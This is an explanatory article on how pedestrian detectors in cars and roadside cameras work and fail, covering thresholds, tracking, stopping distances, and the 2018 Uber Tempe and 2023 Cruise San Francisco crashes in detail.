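# Pedestrian detection in road cameras and self-driving cars: how it fails and what follows

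## How cars and roadside cameras detect people

Pedestrian detection is the automatic finding of people in camera images or other sensor data. The software, called a pedestrian detector, usually draws a box around each person and gives a number for how likely the box is to contain a person. Carmakers use detectors in pedestrian automatic emergency braking, which brakes the car when it computes that the car is about to hit someone, and in driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human driver watches the road. Robotaxis, which usually have nobody at the wheel, need a detector wherever they drive. Roadside detectors let crossing signals hold traffic while someone is still crossing, count people for traffic engineers, and find people in surveillance footage.

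In the United States, crashes killed 7,080 pedestrians in 2024 and injured an estimated 71,635, according to *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Pedestrians made up 18 percent of all road deaths. Some 76 percent of them died in the dark and 20 percent in daylight. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) projects 6,732 deaths for 2025, down 7 percent in the third yearly fall in a row. It uses state counts, which run about 2 percent above the federal ones. Detectors could save the most lives at night, mostly on the larger through roads, where 63 percent of pedestrian deaths occur. We can't work out from these figures how much riskier it is to walk at night, because nobody has good national data on how far Americans walk or at what hour.

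When a system misses a person, the consequences depend on whether a human driver is also watching the road. With driver assistance (level 2 on the industry's scale of automation), the human driver remains responsible, and an attentive one can still brake. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task within set conditions, and at level 4, the level of a robotaxi, it cannot rely on a human to step in. The robotaxi company Waymo claims that gradual improvement cannot safely turn driver assistance into an automated driving system. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that route "a false summit". Waymo has an obvious interest in making this claim, since some of its rivals are taking that route.

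### From a sensor reading to the brakes

Suppose a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb 60 metres ahead of a car. The car's camera takes perhaps ten or thirty still images, called frames, every second. In each frame she is a small patch of pixels, a little darker than the road behind her.

The detector is a neural network trained on many images in which human annotators drew the boxes. It proposes many candidate boxes per frame, and several of them cover the same woman. The box around her whole figure has a confidence score of 0.62, one around her upper body has 0.55, and a third, slightly shifted, has 0.48. A litter bin on the pavement also gets a box, with a score of 0.32.

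The software then compares each box's score with a threshold that engineers fix in advance. It keeps boxes that score at or above the threshold and discards the rest. At a threshold of 0.4, it keeps the woman's three boxes and discards the bin's. Engineers often choose the threshold by trial. *Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025), a comparison of image-recognition models, tried a range of thresholds on a set of validation images and kept the one with the best F1 score. F1 gives equal weight to recall, the share of the objects present that the detector reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are correct. Equal weighting is a reasonable convention for comparing models, but a carmaker has no particular reason to think that missing a pedestrian is only as serious as reporting one who isn't there.

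Three boxes for one woman are two too many. The usual remedy is non-maximum suppression, which takes the box with the highest score and deletes every other box that overlaps it too much. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU): the area two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. Written out as in *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of a recent detector, the rule is

new score of box b = old score, if IoU(M, b) < N; 0, if IoU(M, b) ≥ N

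where M is the best box and N is the overlap limit. The rule has a side effect in crowds. If a child walks close beside an adult, their boxes may overlap by more than N, and the software then deletes a real person as a duplicate. Some newer detectors learn to output a single box per object and need no such step. The developers' own paper, *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), notes that most detectors built on convolutional networks, a standard design for images, still rely on it. YOLO26 itself offers both modes, and the developers recommend the conventional one where accuracy matters more than speed.

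Tracking links the boxes from successive frames, because a box in a single frame doesn't show movement. The woman keeps one identity and a history of positions, from which the software computes her speed and direction. Path prediction then estimates where she will go. At 1.4 metres per second, she will be in the car's lane in about two seconds. Finally, the system compares her predicted path with the car's. If the two meet, it warns the driver, brakes, or does both.

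Any of these steps can fail while the others work. The camera may record too little light, the detector may give the pedestrian a confidence score of only 0.35, the tracker may lose her, the system may wrongly predict that she will stay at the kerb, or the braking command may come late. To a witness, all of these failures look like a car that did not stop, but their remedies have little in common. A better camera, for example, does not fix a faulty method of predicting where she will walk.

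Roadside systems use a shorter version of the same chain. A fixed camera's background hardly changes, unlike a moving camera's, so software can compare each frame with the empty scene and mark whatever is new. The output goes to a signal controller, a traffic count or an operator's screen rather than to a car's brakes.

### What cameras, radar and lidar contribute

Cameras are cheap, and because they record fine detail and colour, they are the best sensor for telling a person from a post. But they need light, and *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of sensors for intelligent vehicles, lists night driving and glare from direct sun as their weak points.

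Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional map of points. It supplies its own light, so darkness does not affect it. It costs more, and heavy rain and fog degrade it. The measurements are also sparse, with gaps between the layers of the scan, so a distant person may reflect only a few pulses. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving systems, also lists poor detection of dark and mirror-like objects as a weakness.

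Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes. It works in the dark and in bad weather, and it measures speed directly, but its low resolution means it does little to identify objects. Metal returns a strong echo, while some other materials, such as wood, are nearly transparent to radar. A person returns a much weaker echo than a car parked beside them.

Most automated driving systems therefore use sensor fusion, which combines data from cameras, lidar and radar into one picture of the surroundings. Waymo, after 200 million driverless miles, holds that cameras alone are not enough for full autonomy at scale. Fusion helps most when the sensors have different weaknesses, and less when the same condition impairs more than one of them. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), another review, rates cameras poor at night and lidar very good, but rates both poor in heavy rain, fog, snow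 or dust. The system must then rely mainly on radar, the sensor least able to recognise a person. Similarly, a dark coat lowers both the contrast for the camera and the reflection for the lidar.

Fusion also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. If the radar picks up a faint echo and the camera detects nobody, a system that acts on either sensor alone will brake more often when nothing is there, but requiring both to agree will make it miss more people.

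### End-to-end networks

The chain above is the older design, in which engineers build each step as a separate program. According to Waymo, the industry began with one module for pedestrians, another for tracking cars and another for traffic lights, but this became unmaintainable as systems grew. The opposite extreme is a pure end-to-end network, which turns pixels into steering and braking commands and learns everything in between from examples of driving. Such a network does not have to contain a box for the woman or a threshold that an engineer could lower.

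Tesla is the best-known advocate of end-to-end AI. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports the argument of Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's driving software, that a network can learn from data the small value judgements that are very hard to write down as rules. Elluswamy also considers the border between perception, prediction and planning ill-defined. This view has some merit, because if perception passes on only a box and a speed for each pedestrian, it leaves out details such as whether she is looking at her phone.

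Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that is trained as a whole but still outputs explicit objects. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time for fast reactions. A slower component, which processes both images and language, handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road. A separate layer checks every planned path before the car follows it. Understanding AI's newsletter article *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that the slower component is very similar to what Tesla and the British company Wayve describe, and that the difference lies in the sensor-fusion component.

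Explicit objects help crash investigators, who can look up whether the system reported a person at a given moment and how it classified them. With a pure end-to-end network, investigators have to infer this. Both designs involve a tradeoff between missing people and braking when nothing is there, but in an end-to-end network that tradeoff is embedded in millions of learned parameters.

### How much road a car needs

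The distance a car covers before it stands still is

distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay between recognition and the brakes taking hold, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car travels before it starts to slow. The second is the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed.

If a car brakes hard at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds, it needs 39 metres to stop from 45 mph (20.1 metres per second), covering 10 metres during the delay and 29 while braking. From 25 mph it needs 14.5 metres.

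| Speed | Delay (m) | Braking (m) | Total (m) | Total if recognition comes 1 s later (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 5.6 | 8.9 | 14.5 | 25.7 |
| 35 mph (15.6 m/s) | 7.8 | 17.5 | 25.3 | 41.0 |
| 45 mph (20.1 m/s) | 10.1 | 28.9 | 39.0 | 59.1 |

At 45 mph, the car travels another 20 metres for each second that it fails to recognise the woman, and that distance is hard to make up. Suppose the system needs 39 metres to stop and recognises her at 30. Solving the formula for a gives the deceleration needed to avoid hitting her, about 10 m/s². Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) use 10 m/s² as the physical limit of a car in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*. If the car brakes at 7 m/s² instead, it hits her at about 25 mph. If it recognises her a full second after the 39-metre point, it hits her at 37 or 38 mph.

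The stopping distance depends on the assumed delay and deceleration. With the 0.3-second delay and the braking limit that Kaul and colleagues assume, a car travelling at 45 mph can stop within 26 metres. On a slippery road that halves the deceleration to 3.5 m/s², the car needs 68 metres.

### The price of a lower threshold

When it starts to rain, the woman's best score drops from 0.62 to 0.35. With a threshold of 0.4, the software now discards her, which is called a miss. An engineer can lower the threshold to 0.3 so that the software detects her again, but it will then also report the litter bin, which scores 0.32, as a person. This is called a false alarm. No threshold can separate people from bins perfectly as long as some people score lower than some bins. A car also passes many bins, posts and shadows for every pedestrian who steps into its path, so even a low rate of false alarms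 per object can add up to a lot of braking.

Needless hard braking is dangerous mainly because the car behind may not stop in time. If both cars are travelling at 45 mph and brake equally hard, they collide unless the gap between them is at least the distance the rear car travels before its driver brakes. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that distance is 30 metres, so the cars would collide at a gap of 15 metres, which is fairly common in traffic. A driver whose car has braked needlessly several times may also switch off automatic braking, where the law and the car allow it.

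Kaul and colleagues studied false alarms and misses in public recordings of real drives. In one recording, the software reported an object 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds when nothing was there. Responding to it required only gentle braking, at most 1.6 m/s², but over the whole episode this added up to a speed reduction of 7.2 m/s for a car travelling at about 8 m/s. In another, the software missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, and avoiding it would have required braking at up to 2.4 m/s². The researchers therefore measure a false alarm by the total speed lost and a miss by the hardest braking required. They also write that a false alarm leads to unnecessary braking and not to real danger, which seems right for an empty road but not for a busy one.

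A second program can flag the conditions in which a detector is unreliable, but in one study such monitors faced the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tested several on a camera detector that sometimes missed a car directly ahead. A neural network left a dangerous miss unflagged in only 0.09 percent of images, but it raised a needless alarm in 77 percent. The researchers' own monitor raised needless alarms in 3 percent of images, but its measured safety gain was zero.

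### From missed frames to a collision

Test results for detectors usually come as a rate per frame or per object, such as missing 5 percent of the people. This rate doesn't measure the risk of hitting someone, which may be far lower or far higher than 5 percent.

Most detection errors involve objects that do not matter. Between 65 and 93 percent of the errors that Kaul and colleagues scored fell below their thresholds for a critical error. But a detector can score well while missing an object that matters. In a scenario from *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a new safety measure, the detector never reports a vehicle approaching from the left on a collision course. Its F1 score still stays between 0.76 and 0.93, because it gets nearly everything else right.

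The tracker can compensate for brief misses by the detector. When the detector misses a tracked person for a frame or two, the tracker assumes she is still on her last known course, and the car keeps braking. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated how many misses it would take to make a crash unavoidable when a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, using a lidar detector that runs at ten frames a second. Their tracker dropped an object after nine misses in a row. In the worst case, a crash became unavoidable after roughly another half-second (five frames) without braking. The detector therefore had to miss the stopped car at least 14 times during an approach of at most 55 frames. Neither a single miss nor two separate runs of nine did any harm.

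The chance of a dangerous sequence of misses rises much faster than the miss rate. In ordinary scenes the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 percent of frames, or 6.7 percent with a margin for sampling error. At the higher rate, if misses occur at random, 14 or more of them would occur in about one approach in 87,000. For crowded scenes the researchers had only 67 images, so the margin was wider and the assumed miss rate rose to 11 percent. That raised the chance of 14 or more misses to one in 485, about 180 times as high.

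All of this assumes that errors occur at random, and Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for unusual objects. If the detector misses an odd-looking car once, it will probably keep missing it. Whether an error persists depends on its cause. Clutter from falling rain can affect one frame and not the next, but a surface that reflects too little laser light will do so for the whole approach. A tracker cannot help in that case, because it can only bridge a gap in a track that already exists.

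The woman in the dark coat was 60 metres away. At 45 mph the car needs 39 metres to stop, so the detector has the other 21 metres, or about one second, to find her. At ten frames a second, that gives it ten frames. If a detector misses her in half of all frames, and each miss is independent of the others, it needs two frames on average to find her, by the formula in *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) (one divided by the recall). The chance that it misses her in all ten is one in 1,024. A detector with a recall of 95 percent over all pedestrians can still be worse for her. If she is among the other 5 percent because of the darkness and her coat, or because she is wearing a printed pattern designed to hide people from detectors, it is likely to miss her in all ten frames.

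## Tempe, 2018: a test car that never classified a woman as a pedestrian

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving division had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental automated driving system. The system was driving, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. It was the first time a self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian.

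Uber gave the car's logs and a replay of its sensor data to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign fault. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) traces, sometimes to the tenth of a second, how the software labelled Herzberg and where it predicted she would go.

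The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a roof-mounted lidar with a range of over 100 metres. The system reported no sensor faults on the trip. The road was dry and had street lighting. Uber's test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times. The failures came after sensing, when the software had to classify what it had detected, predict its path and act.

### What the car recorded

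The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was 107 metres ahead and about 3 metres out from the median, the planted strip between the two directions of traffic. She was walking from the left towards the right-hand lane, where the car was. The table lists the labels the car's software gave her from then on. Its last column shows the steady braking that would have stopped the car before it reached her, calculated from the recorded speeds and distances.

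| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stays still | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stays still | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two | 2.8 to 3.9 |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | 4.1 |
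| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Too late |

For the first three seconds, fairly gentle braking would have been enough to avoid hitting her. The car slowed a little towards the end, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction, and it hit her at 39 mph.

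### Why the software did not predict her path

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already found it) and a typical goal for its label. The usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue in that lane.

When the label changed, however, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. That left it with a single position, which isn't enough to compute a speed or direction. So the software treated Herzberg as standing still each time her label switched to vehicle, to other, or at first to bicycle. If a label lasted for more than one reading, the software began to build a new history, but it also applied the goal and predicted that she would travel along the lane to the car's left. Judging by the lane widths, she walked about 9 metres sideways in those 5.6 seconds, a brisk but fairly ordinary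 pace. A straight line through a few of her past positions would have led into the car's lane.

The software assigned no goal to unknown objects, which it labelled "other". It assumed that they would stay where they were, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. This is a sensible way to treat a traffic cone, but a bad way to treat something the classifier has failed to recognise, because it may be able to move.

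Herzberg might have died even if the software had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. It assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk, and she was 116 metres from the nearest one. It could still have predicted from her measured speed that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian for long enough. Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

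It is less clear why the system never classified her as a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, which draws on documents released before the final report, states that the system could not classify anyone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian. In its final report, the NTSB concluded that the system could identify pedestrians but did not account for them crossing there, although another passage in the report attributes the missing label to the missing crosswalk. The unusual outline of a woman walking beside a bicycle may also have contributed.

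At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The software had just relabelled her as "other" and, without her tracking history, treated her as stationary. It therefore planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later, it labelled her a bicycle again and placed her fully in the car's lane. The system registered an emergency only when it calculated that it could no longer steer around her.

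### The last 1.2 seconds

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. It told investigators that it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need, so it built in the delay and relied on the operator to intervene.

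The NTSB found that the system did not alert the operator when suppression began, although IEEE Spectrum reports that it did. The alert came a second later, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

After the one-second delay, the system would brake up to its limits if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound the alert and slow down gradually. It would not brake hard merely to make an impact less severe. This rule worked badly with the delay. A car that must brake at more than 7 m/s² to stop in time will have to brake far harder after another second of driving, so the system could brake hard after the delay only if the danger had eased in the meantime. If a person was really there and stayed in the way, it would never brake hard.

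Could the car have stopped at 1.2 seconds? Its speed fell from 43.2 to 39 mph over that time, so about 22 metres remained. By the braking-distance formula, v²/(2a), with v at 19.3 metres per second, the car needed

19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres at Uber's limit of 7 m/s²

19.3² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21 metres at 0.92 g, or 9.0 m/s²

Tempe police calculated the second deceleration from the car's capabilities and the grip of the road surface. The car could not have stopped in time within Uber's deceleration limit, but at the police figure it could have stopped with about a metre to spare. This assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly. At this speed the car covers almost 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so any realistic delay uses up the margin.

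Braking could still have made the impact much slower. At a steady 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds out, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph. Uber's jerk limit of 5 m/s³ ruled this out, because the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds just to reach 7 m/s². If Uber had removed action suppression, allowed braking to soften an impact and changed nothing else, the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 24 mph.

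The earlier prediction errors did more harm than action suppression, although action suppression was a poor idea and is the most notorious part of the design. The errors used up more than four seconds in which the car could have stopped without emergency braking.

### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with its own automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, called City Safety. Uber had set up its cars so that City Safety switched off whenever the experimental system was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons: their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

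Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done, with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo ran this simulation on its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The results also look slightly too good for the system's stated limits. City Safety handled pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph and could cut a car's speed by at most 28 mph, and this car was travelling at nearly 44 mph. Better evidence comes from a closed track, where Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. The NTSB concluded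 that an ordinary XC90 might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe. That seems right, so Herzberg would probably have been safer in front of the standard car than in front of the prototype.

Uber had real reasons for switching City Safety off. Two systems that compete for the same brakes can be dangerous. But when Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had solved both problems by moving its own radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system's command would take priority. It could presumably have done so before the crash.

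### What the operator could have seen

In the car's video, Herzberg emerges from the dark about two seconds before the impact, so at first it looked as if no driver could have reacted in time. Wiener Zeitung's *Der Wilde Westen der Roboter-Autos* reported that Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said within days that the collision would have been hard to prevent whether a human or the automated system was driving.

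The video understates how far a driver could see. Four days after the crash, at the same hour, one police officer stood near the median in dark clothes with a bicycle while another drove the crash car towards her. The driver could see her from 194 metres away. This is an upper limit for a real driver, since the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. But NTSB investigators who visited the site at night also found that they could see much further than the video shows.

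An attentive driver would have had an estimated two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. The lower figure allows for the bend before the crash site, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane. The car came out of the bend 74 metres from her, 3.9 seconds before the impact. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. That figure is cautious, since the stopping-distance formula gives about 2.7 seconds.

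A camera inside the car showed that the operator had spent 34 percent of her driving time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes or so. She last looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

Accounts differ on what she was looking at. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators note unusual events, but the tablet's records show no interaction at that time. Streaming records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports her lawyers' later account that she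 was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. In either case she was not watching the road, which was her main task.

### Automation complacency

The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people supervising an automated system monitor it less well than they should, usually because it rarely fails. Researchers have found this in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aircraft crashes, and the NTSB had already found it when a passenger ship ran aground. People also detect failures less reliably when failures are rare, so each improvement in a self-driving car's software makes the human backup worse at catching the failures that remain. The operator had completed this loop 73 times in automated mode.

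Uber had weakened its defences against the problem in the autumn of 2017, when it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until then, one person had watched the road while the other noted events on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one operator, which let it run more cars. The operator now had to look away from the road from time to time to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice if she stopped watching. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that this decision was automation complacency by the company, because testing was going so well that a second person seemed unnecessary.

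Supervisors could have used the cameras inside the cars to see who was paying attention, but they rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The company therefore had good evidence that operators used their phones, but investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked the recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash.

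### Human failure or system design

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking measures against complacency, and it attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

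Two other contributing causes were outside the company. Herzberg crossed where Arizona law forbids it, and blood tests found methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicates impairment. The NTSB could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake. Signs on the median told pedestrians to use the crosswalk, but a brick pattern there looked like a path to the road. The city later replaced it with rocks. The other cause was weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. The state required no application from companies that tested with an operator on board, and the state's committee on self-driving vehicles met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum.

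The case for holding the operator primarily responsible is strong. Uber had trained her, she knew the road, and the rule against phones was clear. Uber's emergency procedure depended entirely on her. If she had been looking ahead, Herzberg would probably have lived, despite all the software's faults.

The case against the design is at least as strong. The software would have made the same errors with any operator, and it did not alert her until there was no time to react. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe, and some of them would predictably be inattentive at any given moment. A backup that depends on all of them watching all the time is weak, and Uber had removed most of the other backups. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reports that Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the actions of both the system and the operator "symptoms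 of a deeper problem".

Naming one probable cause makes the two readings look more opposed than they are. Either an attentive operator or software that kept its tracking history would probably have prevented the death. The design matters more for preventing the next crash, because a company can fix a software rule once for every car, but operators' attention will keep lapsing.

### What Uber changed

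Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

By then Uber had changed each of the rules that had mattered in the Tempe crash. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, let the car brake hard to soften an impact and raised the jerk limit. City Safety now stayed on during automated driving. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, notes that Uber had planned some changes before the crash but doesn't specify which ones.

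Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, and engineers who know what went wrong in a case are likely to fix that case.

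Uber also reported that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms. This answers the concern that led Uber to add the feature, but only for speeds up to 25 mph. Driving a short, slow loop does not show how often the same car would brake unnecessarily at 45 mph, when a needless stop is also more dangerous.

Each car again carried two people. When the person at the wheel looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time at the wheel to four hours per shift, set up a separate safety department and hired specialists to run it. The NTSB welcomed these steps but judged that they only began to address the deficiencies. In August 2020 Uber promised to publish more information on the safety of its self-driving cars (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*).

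The NTSB also wanted rules for other companies. It recommended that NHTSA require safety reports, which were then voluntary, from anyone testing such cars on public roads, and that NHTSA assess them. It asked Arizona to make companies apply for permission and show how they would deal with inattentive operators. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, another company could still have tested in Arizona the way Uber had.

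### How the legal cases ended

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within eleven days of the crash, so no civil court ruled on whether the design was negligent. Insurance Journal's *Uber Settles with Family of Victim of Driverless Accident* (2018) reports that the parties did not disclose the terms.

The company did not face criminal charges either. The local prosecutor's office in Maricopa County had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, without explaining why, and returned the case for a decision on other charges. Polk also warned that the collision video probably did not show events accurately, and asked for an expert to work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

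Prosecutors in Maricopa County charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame, because sending her out alone meant such a crash was bound to happen eventually. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

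## San Francisco, 2023: a robotaxi that dragged a woman it did not recognise beneath it

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a robotaxi. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and had nobody on board. It braked, ran over her and stopped. Then it moved again to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres (20 feet). She survived with severe injuries.

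Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to establish what the company had told regulators, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published the two reports together. Exponent had access to the car's logs, videos and engineers, but the published version of its report is heavily redacted. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford's law school, also notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used the same material but judged the car's design more harshly.

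### What the car recorded

The robotaxi's lidar first detected the woman 38.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and the software correctly classified her as a pedestrian. The robotaxi then waited at a red light in the kerb lane, with the Nissan beside it on the left. After the light turned green, the woman started to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

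| Seconds from impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event | The system's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She enters the crosswalk | Predicts that she will clear its lane; accelerates |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | Keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | Predicts paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but does not consider a collision between them |
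| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Predicts that neither will enter its lane |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | The Nissan carries her along | Loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | None yet |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | She lies just ahead | Detects occupied space; brakes and steers right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her | Registers a side impact |
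| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops on top of her | Starts to pull over 0.05 seconds later |
| 5.8 | Up to 7.7 while pulling over | She is still underneath | Registers a wheel-speed fault; begins to stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | Final stop | None |

Unlike Uber's test car in Tempe, the robotaxi correctly classified the pedestrian while she was on her feet. It stopped doing so once she was tumbling over another car. The last correct label came 0.3 seconds before the impact, and the robotaxi braked because something unidentified was in the road ahead. Designing the software to brake for objects it could not identify was a good decision, but by then braking could slow the car by only half a mile per hour.

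### Could the robotaxi have avoided hitting her?

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided any contact with the woman if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in its lane. The system sent the braking command about half a second later.

The Nissan's impact was a much earlier warning. The robotaxi travelled about 23 metres after that impact before it hit the woman. A car travelling at 17.6 mph can stop in less than 9 metres if it brakes at 7 m/s² after a 0.5-second delay. Exponent nevertheless wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure of 0.78 seconds.

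The main failure was in prediction. The software checked whether the woman or the Nissan would cross the robotaxi's path, but it did not account for what would happen if they hit each other. Exponent said a contributing factor was the failure to anticipate that she might re-enter the lane. Koopman argues that any one of three things was reason enough to treat the situation as high-risk: a pedestrian stranded in a traffic lane, a car hitting her, and that car braking hard. Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect the software to track her through such a collision, and one called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". They have a point about tracking, but a car doesn't need to track a tumbling body precisely to slow down when a vehicle beside it has just hit someone.

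Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for speeding up while she was still crossing its lane. Its speed more than doubled in those 2.6 seconds, because the software had correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or otherwise act to protect them. A more cautious approach would have left more room to stop when she came back into its lane.

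### What a human driver would have done

Exponent compared the robotaxi with an attentive human driver. It assumed that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and that stopping from this speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. A driver would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop, but only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts. Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

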